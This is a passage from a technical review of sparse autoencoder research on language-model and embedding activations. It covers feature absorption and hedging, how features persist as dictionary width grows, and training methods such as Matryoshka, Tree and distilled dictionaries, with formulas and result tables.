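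Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which feature $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the summed frequency of every feature after the $m$ most common ones. The dictionary recovers feature $i$ if

$$p_i \geq C\,T(m),$$

where the constant $C$ doesn't depend on $m$ or $M$. As the dictionary widens, $T(m)$ shrinks and more features clear the bar. Features that a narrow dictionary recovers should therefore reappear in every wider one.

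The theorem has several conditions:

- The dictionary may use exactly $K$ active latents per input, the same number as the features.
- Its loss, which is squared error with no sparsity penalty, must be within a constant factor of the best possible.
- Any small set of its directions must be well separated, so that no two latents nearly coincide.
- For every pair of features, each must sometimes be active without the other.
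- Feature strengths must vary over their whole range, in all combinations.

The guarantee is also fairly weak. If the frequency of the $n$th most common feature falls as $1/n^2$, the number of guaranteed features grows only with the square root of the width, so quadrupling the width doubles the number. Under Zipf's law, where frequency falls as $1/n$, the theorem guarantees almost nothing. Even with $C = 1$, it wouldn't guarantee the single most common feature until the dictionary could hold more than a third of all features. The researchers acknowledge their bound is loose, and their simulated dictionaries recovered far more features than it guarantees.

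A hierarchy breaks the condition on pairs, since a child is never active without its parent. Another theorem covers families of one parent and two children, where exactly one child is active whenever the parent is. A dictionary recovers the whole family if the parent is active often enough compared with the families that don't fit. The theorem guarantees when the latents fire but not their directions.

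This is consistent with the proof that sparsity rewards absorption because the two make different assumptions about strength. In the proof about $\delta$, the parent and child both always have strength 1. When strengths vary, absorption causes errors on inputs where the parent is too weak compared with the child. The theorem assumes that such inputs occur, for example a token that registers strongly as "labrador" and only faintly as "dog", so every $\delta$ above zero causes errors. Whether language models have strong children with weak parents is an empirical question.

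### Persistence from 512 to 131,072 latents

Tests of the theory used two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 (3,072 dimensions) and llama-embed-nemotron-8b (4,096 dimensions). Embedding models convert a whole text into a single vector so that software can compare texts. The TopK dictionaries were trained on about 90 million texts at nine widths, doubling from 512 to 131,072. The limit on active latents was 32 for widths up to 4,096, 64 for widths from 8,192 to 32,768, and 128 for the two largest widths.

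To compare two dictionaries, the researchers paired latents whose decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, using each latent at most once. A latent is persistent if it has a partner in every wider dictionary. At width 4,096, 72.6 percent of the Gemini latents and 69.4 percent of the Nemotron latents were persistent across all five wider dictionaries. Pairing latents by the correlation of their activations instead, with the same 0.7 threshold, gave 59.7 and 66.4 percent.

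These numbers are easier to judge beside two controls that the researchers ran on the Gemini dictionaries. One retrained a dictionary from a new random start, and the other retrained it with a limit of 128 active latents. The table gives the share of latents that found a partner:

| Width | New random start, same width | Limit of 128, same width | Every wider dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 76.0% | 59.2% |
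| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.0% | 72.6% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 50.3% | 48.5% |

At width 32,768, almost half of the latents fail to reappear when the dictionary is retrained from a different random initialization. Widening the dictionary removes only a few more, so most of the instability at that size comes from retraining rather than width. At width 512, in the range where hedging should be worst, the instability comes mostly from width. Nearly every latent reappears after retraining, but 41 percent have no match in at least one of the eight wider dictionaries.

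Persistent latents also tended to be more common. In both models, at the three widths from 16,384 to 65,536, a randomly chosen persistent latent fired on more texts than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80 to 92 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no relation. This fits the recovery principle and the frequency threshold in the Claude dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues review, report that stable latents carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while unstable ones mostly respond to rare surface forms.

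Training data mattered more. Dictionaries with 16,384 latents trained on different text collections shared 26 to 59 percent of their directions. At most 15 percent of principal components, the directions of greatest variance in the data, were shared.

High persistence is compatible with the large share of novel latents in GPT-2, because persistence is measured as a share of the narrow dictionary and novelty as a share of the wide one. The 2,974 persistent Gemini latents at width 4,096 make up 73 percent of that dictionary but correspond to only 2.3 percent of the widest one. A wide dictionary can therefore keep most of a narrow one's latents and still consist almost entirely of latents that the narrow one lacks.

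### Parent features that fade and return

The theory also predicts that, in a narrow dictionary, one latent covers a general concept's whole family. At intermediate widths, the dictionary has a latent for each parent-child combination and none that covers the family. The parent latent should return once the dictionary has room for the parent and every child separately. The theory's term for this is mesoscale splitting, since it affects only the middle of the range.

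They tested it on three hierarchies with known labels. For each category, they chose the latent and firing threshold with the best F1 on half of the data, then measured F1 on the other half.

| Hierarchy | Items | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Word prefixes | 200,000 English words | 26 first letters, 216 two-letter prefixes |
| Geography | 69,182 cities | 6 continents, 87 countries |
| Living things | 123,495 species | 499 groups, from kingdom to genus |

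In all three hierarchies, average F1 generally rose with width at every level, from the most general categories to the most specific, and peaked at 65,536 or 131,072 latents. The number of parent-child pairs in which each category had its own latent with an F1 above 0.6 also rose with width.

The geography result shows only what a dictionary can do when the input makes the parent concept explicit. The researchers embedded questions such as "what continent is Paris in" because no dictionary of any width could reliably detect the continent without the question.

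The letter "a" shows the fading and the return. The table gives the recall of the latent that best detected words starting with "a" in the Gemini dictionaries, for four groups of those words:

| Width | Active latents allowed | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 32 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 128 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

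Across the 1,157 test words in these groups, recall was 96 percent at width 512, 37 percent at 2,048 and 96 percent again at 131,072. At width 2,048, separate latents covered the "ab", "ap" and "as" words, with recalls between 78 and 89 percent. These latents had absorbed the "a" feature, since their decoder directions contained the "a" direction of the widest dictionary with a weight of about 0.35, alongside the direction for their own prefix.

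In the widest dictionary, the child latents for "a" prefixes no longer showed a shared "a" direction. Such a direction would make their decoder directions similar, but their median cosine similarity fell from 0.144 at width 32,768 to 0.008 at 131,072.

The researchers also searched the widest Gemini dictionary for hierarchies without using labels, and found 114,762 parent-child pairs, such as "food" and "potatoes". This confirms that general and specific latents coexist in one dictionary, but it doesn't measure how often absorption occurs. A pair counted only if the parent's latent fired on at least 70 percent of the child's cases, so the search excluded heavily absorbed pairs but included mildly absorbed ones.

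### A theory in which splitting goes on

Dorrell instead concludes that a dictionary of unlimited width trained with an L1 penalty would end up with one active latent per input, because one latent pointing at an input always incurs a smaller penalty than two that share it.

Inputs can share a latent if they lie on the same ray, a line that extends in one direction from the bias. Dorrell shows that the number of latents in the smallest optimal dictionary depends on how many rays the data occupy. With a very small penalty, the best bias is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data. With a larger penalty, inputs close to the bias need no latent. In a simulation with cross-shaped data, a dictionary with 30 latents used only four, one for each arm.

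In the animal example, 75 percent of tokens contain no animal, so the best bias is zero. The other tokens lie on eleven rays, one for "animal" alone and one for "animal" with each species, so eleven latents are enough. The best dictionary is the fully absorbed one. Widening it would never bring back the complete "animal" latent, because no dictionary can do better than the absorbed one.

The count stops at eleven only because all strengths are 1. If the strengths of "animal" and "dog" varied independently, every ratio between them would define a new ray, and a wider dictionary could keep splitting "dog" into more latents. The number of rays also grows quickly when features combine freely. Twenty independent features have over a million possible combinations, and in the limit each would have its own latent.

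Language-model dictionaries are far from that limit, since guaranteeing a solution could require more latents than there are pairs of training inputs. Dorrell's result is still relevant to how dictionaries change as they widen. Under an L1 penalty, wider dictionaries learn finer combinations, whereas under the recovery principle they learn more true features and then stop. The earlier SAEBench measurements, in which absorption rose between 16,000 and 65,000 latents, favor the L1 account, which is the less hopeful of the two.

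### Does sparsity explain the conflict?

The theories reward different things. The L1 penalty in Dorrell's analysis charges for every unit of activation, so combining features always saves something. The recovery principle limits the number of active latents and gives no reward for using fewer. Two dictionaries for the animal example show the difference, each with eleven latents:

| | Correct dictionary | Fully absorbed dictionary |
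|---|---|---|
| Average total activation, which an L1 penalty charges for | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Squared error with at most two active latents | 0 | 0 |
| Squared error with at most one active latent | 0.20 | 0 |

A species token has two features. The absorbed dictionary has no advantage when two latents are allowed to be active, but a large advantage when only one is. Under an L1 penalty, it always has an advantage.

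A control on the letter prefixes gives the best evidence for this explanation. When the researchers gave the narrower dictionaries the same limit as the widest, 128 active latents, the "a" latent no longer faded at intermediate widths. So the fading was probably caused by too strict a limit, and the return at large widths at least partly by relaxing it. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* therefore supports the idea that width alone restores lost parents less strongly than the "a" table suggests.

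Their simulations are consistent with this. With eight true features active per input and a limit of eight active latents, between 92 and 99 percent of the latents trained on hierarchical data were persistent by activation. A much stricter limit reduced persistence by activation in particular. Absorption would have this effect because it changes when a parent's latent fires but not its direction.

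Sparsity may not explain everything, though. In SAEBench, wider TopK dictionaries had more absorption even at the same limit on active latents. That comparison covered 2 to 9 active latents per 100 dimensions, a range that includes the widest embedding dictionaries for the Gemini model, which had about 4. For sparsity to be the full explanation, Gemma 2 must have more features active on each token than the embedding model has on each text, and both numbers are unknown.

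### Embeddings and tokens

The type of model could explain that difference. An embedding model summarizes a text in one vector, and in the prefix test each text was a single word. A token's activations in a language model also encode grammar, position, surrounding context and whatever the model needs to predict the next word, so more features compete for the same number of active latents.

The measures also differ. The embedding study used the F1 of the best single latent, which stays high even when the latent fires weakly on a word, provided it passes the threshold. The SAEBench score also counts the part of the parent's direction that other latents supply when the main latent fires. A wider dictionary could therefore have both more partial absorption and a higher F1.

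None of these studies changed the type of model while keeping the dictionaries and tests the same. The recovery principle paper names the internal activations of language models as the natural next test. Until someone runs it, the paper's results are good evidence about embedding models but only suggestive about language models. Shi and colleagues cite one encouraging result from networks that play board games, in which dictionaries with 8,192 latents captured known properties of the board better than those with 4,096, although the usual scores without labels could not distinguish the two sizes.

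### How the matching rule changes the count

A persistence figure also depends on what counts as the same latent. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that similarity of decoder directions and similarity of activations can disagree completely. Even when the dictionaries reconstruct their inputs exactly, two latents can have identical directions and never fire together, or have directions at right angles and fire in perfect proportion.

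The animal example shows how large the effect on a count can be. The table compares the fully absorbed dictionary with the one-latent dictionary and a correct dictionary with all eleven features. Every rule has a cutoff of 0.7. The exclusive rule, which the embedding study also used, accepts a pair only if neither latent has any other possible partner.

| Matching rule | Matches for the one-latent dictionary | Matches for the correct dictionary |
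|---|---|---|
| Decoder directions, each latent used once | 1 of 1 | 11 of 11 |
| Decoder directions, exclusive | 0 of 1 | 0 of 11 |
| Activations, each latent used once | 0 of 1 | 10 of 11 |

The standard rule for comparing directions treats the absorbed and correct dictionaries as the same, even though the absorbed dictionary's "animal" latent misses 80 percent of animals. Comparing activations reveals the damage, since that latent's correlation with the correct one is about 0.40. The exclusive rule rejects everything, because "animal" resembles all the species latents that have absorbed it.

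The cutoff matters as much. An absorbed species latent has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the true species direction, so raising the cutoff from 0.70 to 0.75 would reduce the eleven matches to one. Labels such as "novel" are equally unreliable. By the rule of Leask and colleagues, none of the eleven absorbed latents is novel compared with the one-latent dictionary, and all ten new species would count as refinements, because each species latent has a similarity of 0.74 with the old "animal" latent.

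Comparing activations doesn't remove absorption from a persistence figure either. If a latent for a rare concept loses some of its cases to absorption, its correlation with the complete latent is about the square root of the share it keeps. A latent that still fires on half its cases has a correlation of about 0.71, which passes a cutoff of 0.7. The 60 to 66 percent of latents that were persistent by activation could therefore include many with a recall near 50 percent.

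The same arithmetic applies to splitting. Suvorikova and colleagues show that if a latent splits into pieces that never fire together, its activation similarity with each piece is the square root of that piece's share of the original latent's energy (its average squared activation). If it splits into two equal halves, the similarity is 0.71 for each, so the old latent counts as persistent, with one half as its match, and the other half counts as new. If it splits into three equal parts, the similarity is 0.58 for each, and the old latent counts as lost.

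Their alternative uses optimal transport. It treats each dictionary as energy spread over its latents and finds the most efficient way to move one dictionary's energy onto the other. Instead of a yes-or-no match, each latent gets a set of shares that describe where its energy goes. They prove that, for one general and one specific feature whose strengths stay in proportion, the share of the general latent's energy that moves to the absorbing latent equals the share that latent absorbed.

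In the animal example, this method assigns 20 percent of the correct "animal" latent's energy to the remaining "animal" latent and 8 percent to each of the ten species latents. These shares measure the absorption directly, whereas the standard rule for directions gives a perfect match. In a full dictionary, the shares are only approximate because all the latents compete for the same energy. The method also requires a comparison dictionary with a complete "animal" latent, and a researcher who had one would already know what the wider dictionary was missing.

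## Training methods that reduce absorption or hedging

If sparsity causes absorption and squared error causes hedging, then changing how a dictionary is trained should change how much of each it shows. On toy data, tying the encoder to the decoder stops absorption but not hedging, and replacing the squared error with the unsquared length of the error vector often stops hedging. Researchers could also test the methods below on language models.

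### Nested dictionaries

The best-known method is the Matryoshka dictionary, named after Russian nesting dolls, which did best on absorption in the SAEBench comparison. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, order the latents and choose several cutoffs, for example the first 2,048, the first 6,144 and so on up to the full width. The latents before each cutoff form a level, and every level has to reconstruct the input without the latents that come after it. The loss adds up the errors:

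$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|^2.$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of cutoffs and $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. A further term, common in TopK designs, revives dead latents.

The inner levels discourage absorption by increasing the reconstruction error it causes. Suppose again that "starts with S" appears alone on 20 percent of inputs and together with "short" on 5 percent. The inner level contains only the parent's latent, and an L1 penalty with a coefficient of 0.1 applies at both levels. Full absorption would lower the penalty by about 0.003 in the full dictionary and by 0.005 in the inner level. But the inner level has no other latent to represent the parent's direction on "short", so its squared error on those inputs would rise from 1 to 2, adding 0.05 to the average loss.

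Bussmann and colleagues first tested this on 20 synthetic features arranged in a tree. In a standard dictionary, a parent feature's latent switched off whenever one of its child features appeared. In a Matryoshka dictionary, the parents' latents stayed on, and the decoder directions closely matched the true feature directions.

The next experiment used a small language model trained on children's stories. A standard dictionary with 300 latents had one for female words, which fired on "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In a standard dictionary with 1,000 latents, the matching latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka dictionary with 25,000 latents had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue", but its general latent for female words had no such gaps.

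The largest test used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents in five levels. These are the results at an L0 of 40:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The second row matters as much as the first for a feature count. The standard dictionary uses about 78 latents for 26 letters, and the Matryoshka dictionary uses about 26. The Matryoshka latents also overlapped less. Following Leask and colleagues, the researchers trained a second dictionary on the decoder directions of a slightly smaller Matryoshka dictionary. The second dictionary explained 42 percent of the variance in those directions, compared with 55 percent for a standard dictionary.

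Matryoshka dictionaries have slightly worse reconstruction and took about 50 percent longer to train. On a model trained to play chess, however, they captured the board state no better than other designs.

The levels protect a parent's latent only from children in later levels. If "dog" and "labrador" both fall in the last level, nothing in the loss prevents "labrador" from absorbing "dog". In the Gemma dictionary, the last level adds 34,816 latents, more than half of the total, and they train much as they would in a standard dictionary. A token's first letter is among its most general features, so the spelling test probably measures the best-protected part of the dictionary.

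### Why the inner levels hedge

Each inner level of a Matryoshka SAE is a narrow dictionary, and narrow dictionaries hedge. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues argue that Matryoshka training therefore reduces absorption but increases hedging.

The two-feature example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the parent's latent fires at 1 whenever the parent is present, and let its decoder direction be $f_1 + b f_2$, so that $b$ measures how much of the child it contains. The full dictionary has a latent for the child, which can supply whatever is missing when both features appear. The blend therefore costs the full dictionary only $p_{10}b^2$, the error on inputs with the parent alone. The inner level has no latent for the child, so its error is $p_{10}b^2 + p_{11}(1-b)^2$. If the inner level's loss has weight $\beta$ and the full dictionary's has weight 1, the total is lowest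 at

$$b = \frac{\beta\, p_{11}}{(1+\beta)\,p_{10} + \beta\, p_{11}}.$$

With the same probabilities as before, this gives:

| Weight of the inner level, $\beta$ | Child's component in the parent's decoder, $b$ |
|---|---|
| 0 (standard dictionary) | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 1 (Matryoshka with two levels) | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.17 |
| Very large (a separate narrow dictionary) | 0.20 |

A Matryoshka dictionary with two levels hedges about half as much as a separate narrow dictionary, because the full dictionary's loss counteracts hedging. Adding levels weakens this effect. For example, if there are five equally weighted levels and the child's latent is in the last, the other four lack it, which is equivalent to $\beta = 4$.

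By the same reasoning, Matryoshka training is better overall for the animal example. With one latent in the inner level and eleven in the full dictionary, the "animal" latent fires on every animal instead of 20 percent of them. Its decoder direction has a component of about 0.07 along each species direction, so its cosine similarity with the true "animal" direction is still 0.98. A coverage test would find all eleven concepts.

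Evidence from language models is indirect. Bussmann and colleagues tried a version in which the larger levels' losses could not adjust the smaller levels' latents, so each inner level learned as a separate narrow dictionary would. At low L0, it had less absorption than the normal version but did worse on sparse probing and on preserving the language model's predictions. More hedging would explain this pattern, but they did not measure hedging.

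### Weighting the levels

Hedging adds some of a child feature's direction to the encoder of the parent's latent, and absorption subtracts some. Chanin and colleagues therefore gave each level of a Matryoshka dictionary its own weight, $\beta_m$, so that the two errors could cancel, and called the result a balance Matryoshka dictionary. With every weight at 1 it is an ordinary Matryoshka dictionary, and with every weight except the last at 0 it is a standard sparse autoencoder.

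One experiment used four orthogonal features, a parent and three children. The parent appeared on 25 percent of inputs, and each child appeared on 15 percent of the parent's inputs. The inner level held one latent. Training started from the correct dictionary, so any error came from the loss pulling the latents away from it. With a very large weight on the inner level, the parent's encoder gained positive components of all three children, and with a weight of 0 it gained negative ones. At a weight of 0.25 the two effects nearly canceled, and the dictionary was close to correct.

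The cancellation works only in the encoder. Absorption does not change the parent's decoder direction, so it cannot offset the component that hedging adds there. At a weight of 0.25 that component is small, about 0.03 for each child by the formula above.

The children in this example were easy to balance because they were equally common. When Chanin and colleagues made them occur in 2, 20 and 50 percent of the parent's inputs, no single weight suited all three. The best compromise, 0.17, left the parent's latent slightly hedged towards the most common child, while the rarest child was slightly absorbed.

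This may be because, according to the formula, the parent's decoder at that weight contains about 0.13 of the most common child but only 0.003 of the rarest. The more of a child the decoder already contains, the more the inner level gains if the parent's latent fires extra strongly on that child's inputs, which is the encoder's side of hedging. Absorption lowers an L1 penalty by about the same amount on each such input, whichever child is present. Hedging therefore dominates for common children and absorption for rare ones. Chanin and colleagues suggest learning a separate weight for each latent, but did not try it.

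The researchers tested whether one compromise still helps in a language model, where child features occur at every frequency. They trained BatchTopK dictionaries with an L0 of 40 on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with levels of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents. Each level's weight was the multiplier times the weight of the next larger level, so a multiplier of 0.75 gave weights of 0.32, 0.42, 0.56, 0.75 and 1. They trained ten dictionaries from different random starts for each multiplier.

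Scores for sparse probing, splitting, and targeted probe perturbation were best at a multiplier of about 0.75, where absorption also stayed low. Targeted probe perturbation trains one classifier per class, removes the latents most relevant to one class, and checks whether only that class's classifier gets worse.

By contrast, the score for spurious correlation removal kept improving at higher multipliers. This test starts with a classifier trained on data where two properties always occur together, such as profession and gender, and measures whether removing a few latents makes the classifier ignore the unwanted one. Both tests are supposed to measure whether the dictionary isolates concepts, and Chanin and colleagues say they don't fully understand why the results differ. The tests may be flawed, since *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* found problems on synthetic data with scores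 that depend on removing latents.

Bussmann and colleagues had also tried unequal weights, weighting each level by the number of latents it adds, but recommended against them. This weighting brought the language model's predictions closer to those with a standard dictionary but worsened absorption and spurious correlation removal. The two recommendations may conflict less than they seem to, because mild down-weighting could help even if severe down-weighting brings absorption back. With the five levels Bussmann and colleagues normally used, their rule would give the smallest level only 6 percent of the largest level's weight, compared with 32 percent at a multiplier of 0.75.

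A multiplier of 0.75 should also reduce hedging only modestly. If the child's latent is in the last of five levels, the formula gives $b = 0.14$, compared with 0.17 for equal weights. Less hedging could explain the better scores, but so could the looser constraint on the full dictionary. The hedging degree could help separate these explanations, but Chanin and colleagues did not report it for these dictionaries.

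### Choosing how many latents may fire

Every result at an L0 of 40 depends on 40 being a reasonable setting, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that it is usually too low.

Their main synthetic experiment has 50 correlated features in 100 dimensions, with 11 present on an average input. They trained BatchTopK dictionaries with 50 latents at L0 values of 5, 11 and 18. At 11, the dictionary learned every feature. At 5, every latent was a blend of features. At 18, some latents were blends, but many were correct.

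At a low L0 of 5, a dictionary made of the true features had an average squared error of 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained dictionary, which had blended latents. Researchers usually compare designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, and on such a plot the dictionary of true features would look worse.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso extend their two-feature proof to any number of orthogonal features, for a TopK dictionary with tied weights and no bias. Suppose latent $i$ fires on some inputs where feature $j$ is present but the TopK limit excludes latent $j$. Tilting latent $i$ towards feature $j$ by a small amount $\epsilon$ lowers the squared error on those inputs by about $2\epsilon$ times the product of the two features' strengths. The error on all other inputs rises by at most an amount proportional to $\epsilon^2$. A small enough tilt therefore lowers the loss, so the correct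 dictionary is not a local minimum if some input has more features than the limit allows.

Since strengths are positive, this argument predicts only positive blends. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also apply it to the negative blends in their experiments, but those require something the proof omits, such as a bias.

Whether L0 falls or rises during training also matters. When L0 started at 20 and was gradually lowered to 11, the dictionary still learned the correct features. When it started at 2 and was raised to 11, many latents stayed wrong. Setting L0 too low early in training can do damage that raising it later doesn't repair.

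For a language model nobody knows how many features are present, so they propose a proxy. Blended latents share components, which makes their decoder directions more similar. The proxy is the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of latents:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{M}{2}} \sum_{i<j} |\cos(d_i, d_j)|,$$

where $M$ is the width and $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$. A researcher trains dictionaries at a range of L0 values and looks for the one with the lowest $c_{\text{dec}}$. In the synthetic experiment the minimum was at the correct value of 11.

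They then trained dictionaries with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In both models, $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Average sparse probing performance across more than 100 tasks peaked near the same L0. Most of the public dictionaries they surveyed had an L0 below 100.

The proxy is better at ruling out bad L0 values than at finding the best one. For layer 5 of Gemma, its curve was nearly flat over a wide range above 200. A single L0 may not suit every latent. At an L0 of 750, some latents in a BatchTopK dictionary seemed cleaner than at 200, while others seemed to have become blends of features. JumpReLU dictionaries did better than BatchTopK ones at high L0, perhaps because each latent has its own threshold.

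*Sparse but Wrong* doesn't measure absorption, but $c_{\text{dec}}$ should in principle increase with it, because absorption adds the parent's direction to every child's decoder. In the animal example, $c_{\text{dec}}$ is 0 for the correct dictionary and 0.54 for the fully absorbed one. In a dictionary with 32,768 latents, however, the average covers 537 million pairs, and pairs from the same family would be a tiny share of them. $c_{\text{dec}}$ therefore probably detects the faint blends spread across nearly all latents much better than it detects absorption.

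SAEBench found that the advantage of Matryoshka dictionaries often disappeared above an L0 of 200. If 200 is about the right L0 for Gemma, Matryoshka training is partly repairing damage caused by setting L0 too low. But raising L0 also has a drawback, since Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that letter latents became too broad as L0 rose.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained narrow dictionaries, with 25 latents for the 50 features. The best L0 was about 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common features present on an input. Even at that L0, the latents blended features because the dictionary was too narrow. Wider dictionaries need a higher L0, so comparing widths at a fixed L0 puts the wider ones further below their best setting, which may cause some of their extra absorption.

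### Building the hierarchy into the dictionary

Matryoshka training encourages general latents to come first but doesn't record which latents are children of which. *Tree SAE* arranges latents in layers and assigns each one a parent in an earlier layer. A latent can fire only if its parent also fires. Latents with no other parent attach to a root that is always on. The loss is the same kind of nested sum as in a Matryoshka dictionary.

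Allowing a child latent to fire only when its parent fires prevents the child from absorbing the parent's cases. If the "starts with S" latent did not fire on "short", the "short" latent could not fire either, and the dictionary would lose both features on that token. Latents that are not children of the parent could still absorb its cases.

A fixed tree wastes latents whose parents rarely fire, so training periodically moves dead latents to parents that fire often or reconstruct poorly. In one test with four layers, this brought the share of dead latents close to zero, while without it 8 percent of the latents in one layer stayed dead. The researchers still list a high number of dead latents as a limitation of the design, so its width overstates the number of live latents more than the width of other designs does.

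All the dictionaries were trained on layer 5 of GPT-2 small. With 24,576 latents and an L0 between 32 and 80, Tree dictionaries had about as little absorption and splitting as Matryoshka dictionaries, and both had much less than TopK dictionaries. Tree dictionaries also reconstructed the activations better than either.

Recording the tree helps to check a common test for hierarchy, in which one latent counts as the parent of another if it fires on nearly all the inputs that activate the other. By that test, a latent for time expressions such as "weekdays" and "morning" was the parent of a latent for words like "Republican" and "Democrat", because it fired faintly on those words. *Tree SAE* adds a second condition. It trains a linear probe to find the direction of the child's concept and requires the decoder directions of both latents to be among the five most similar to it. More pairs met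 both conditions in Tree dictionaries than in the other designs. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* used firing patterns to find 114,762 parent-child pairs in an embedding model, so some of those pairs may be accidental in the same way.

A strict tree has two drawbacks. First, errors accumulate down the branches, because a latent misses every case that its parent misses. If each latent in a chain of four fires on 95 percent of the cases its parent passes on to it, the last has a recall of at most 81 percent. Second, many concepts overlap without being nested. The latent for the letters "st" in Gemma absorbed many S words but also fired on "isStatic". Under "starts with S" it would miss cases like "isStatic", and outside that branch it could go on absorbing S words. The researchers suggest a softer rule as a next step.

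Matching pursuit, which picks latents one at a time, is another way to learn hierarchical features. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) uses it to build a dictionary, assuming that a child feature's direction is orthogonal to its parent's. According to *Tree SAE*, this dictionary recovered a synthetic hierarchy better than a Matryoshka dictionary did. On GPT-2, it reconstructed activations best of all the designs but did much worse than a plain TopK dictionary on absorption and splitting. Success on a small synthetic hierarchy is therefore weak evidence that a method will reduce absorption in a language model.

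### Keeping directions apart

Since absorption makes a child's decoder direction overlap with its parent's, another option is to penalize overlap. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) trains TopK dictionaries with such a penalty:

$$\ell(x) = \frac{\|\hat{x} - x\|}{\|x\|} + \mu\, \|\mathrm{tril}(D^{\top} D)\|_F^2.$$

$D$ is the matrix of decoder directions. The second term adds up the squared dot products between them, counting each pair once, and $\mu$ sets its strength.

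In the proof about $\delta$, the parent's and child's decoder directions, scaled to length 1, have a dot product of $\delta/\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which reaches 0.71 at full absorption. With an L1 coefficient of 0.1 and a child feature present on 5 percent of inputs, adding an overlap penalty with $\mu = 0.05$ moves the best $\delta$ within the proof's family of dictionaries from 1 to about 0.05. Some absorption remains because, for small $\delta$, it lowers the L1 penalty in proportion to $\delta$ but raises the overlap penalty only in proportion to $\delta^2$.

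The penalty does less to reduce hedging. If a latent contains part of a missing feature that no other latent contains, no pair of directions overlaps and the penalty is zero. The first term of the loss may help more, since it uses the length of the error rather than its square.

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) uses a slightly different penalty in a two-level dictionary. It pushes the encoder direction of each top-level latent to be orthogonal to the decoder directions of all the other top-level latents. This is meant to discourage duplicates, such as several latents for "dog", and the researchers found that it also greatly reduced the number of dead latents.

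This version has no effect on absorption in the simple case. In the proof, the parent's encoder is $f_1 - \delta f_2$ and the child's decoder is $f_2 + \delta f_1$, so their dot product is $\delta - \delta = 0$. The child's encoder, $f_2$, is also orthogonal to the parent's decoder, $f_1$. The penalty is therefore zero for every dictionary in the family, from correct to fully absorbed. A method that produces fewer duplicates and fewer dead latents can thus make a feature count look better while the general latents still fail to fire on some inputs where their features are present.

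Both penalties assume that a network's features are nearly at right angles. Prieto and colleagues found that small networks give related words such as "December" and "Christmas" overlapping directions. For features like these, a penalty on overlap would push the latents away from the directions the network uses.

### Distilling a stable core

Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the latents that matter most to the language model and train new dictionaries around them. Starting from a public Matryoshka dictionary for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, they repeated the following cycle seven times:

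1. Score each latent in the smallest level. The score multiplies the latent's activation by how sensitive the model's next-token loss is to the latent's decoder direction.
2. Keep the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90 percent of the total score. This set is the core.
3. Train a new dictionary with 65,536 latents in which the core's encoder directions are frozen and everything else starts from random values.

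The final core is the 197 latents selected in both of the last two cycles. The researchers then trained new dictionaries around it at six L0 targets from 20 to 640. The new dictionaries matched or beat ordinary Matryoshka dictionaries on several SAEBench scores and clearly improved on absorption. Automated interpretation scores fell sharply at the lowest L0 values.

The core latents were exempt from the sparsity limit in the main experiment, so these dictionaries had extra active latents. Since a higher L0 reduces absorption, that alone might have explained the gain. However, the overall trends were similar in control versions where the core latents had to compete under the usual limit.

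Freezing the encoder prevents absorption because a latent with a frozen encoder direction can't learn to stop firing where a more specific latent fires. Freezing would also preserve any hedging already present. The core comes from the smallest level of a Matryoshka dictionary, where hedging should be worst, so later cycles would keep the core's blended encoder directions.

The 197 latents in the final core are not a count of Gemma's features, because the core depends on the L0 used during distillation. In shorter runs, few latents carried over from one cycle to the next at an L0 between 20 and 80, many did at 160 and 320, and training collapsed at 640. The last two selections are also not independent, because the seventh dictionary trained with the sixth core frozen in place. A latent in the final core stayed useful when everything around it changed, which is weaker evidence than if training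 had found it again from scratch. As a control, the researchers froze 197 random encoder directions instead, and training drove their activity almost to zero, so the distilled directions do carry something the dictionary needs.

### Which methods faced both tests

| Method | Language model | Widths | Absorption measured? | Hedging measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | Gemma 2 2B | About 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 | Yes | No |
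| Balance Matryoshka | Gemma 2 2B | 32,768 | Yes | Only on synthetic data |
| Choice of L0 | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B | 32,768 | No | Indirectly, through $c_{\text{dec}}$ |
| Tree | GPT-2 small | 6,144, 24,576 and 49,152 | Yes | No |
| Distilled Matryoshka | Gemma 2 2B | 65,536 | Yes | No |

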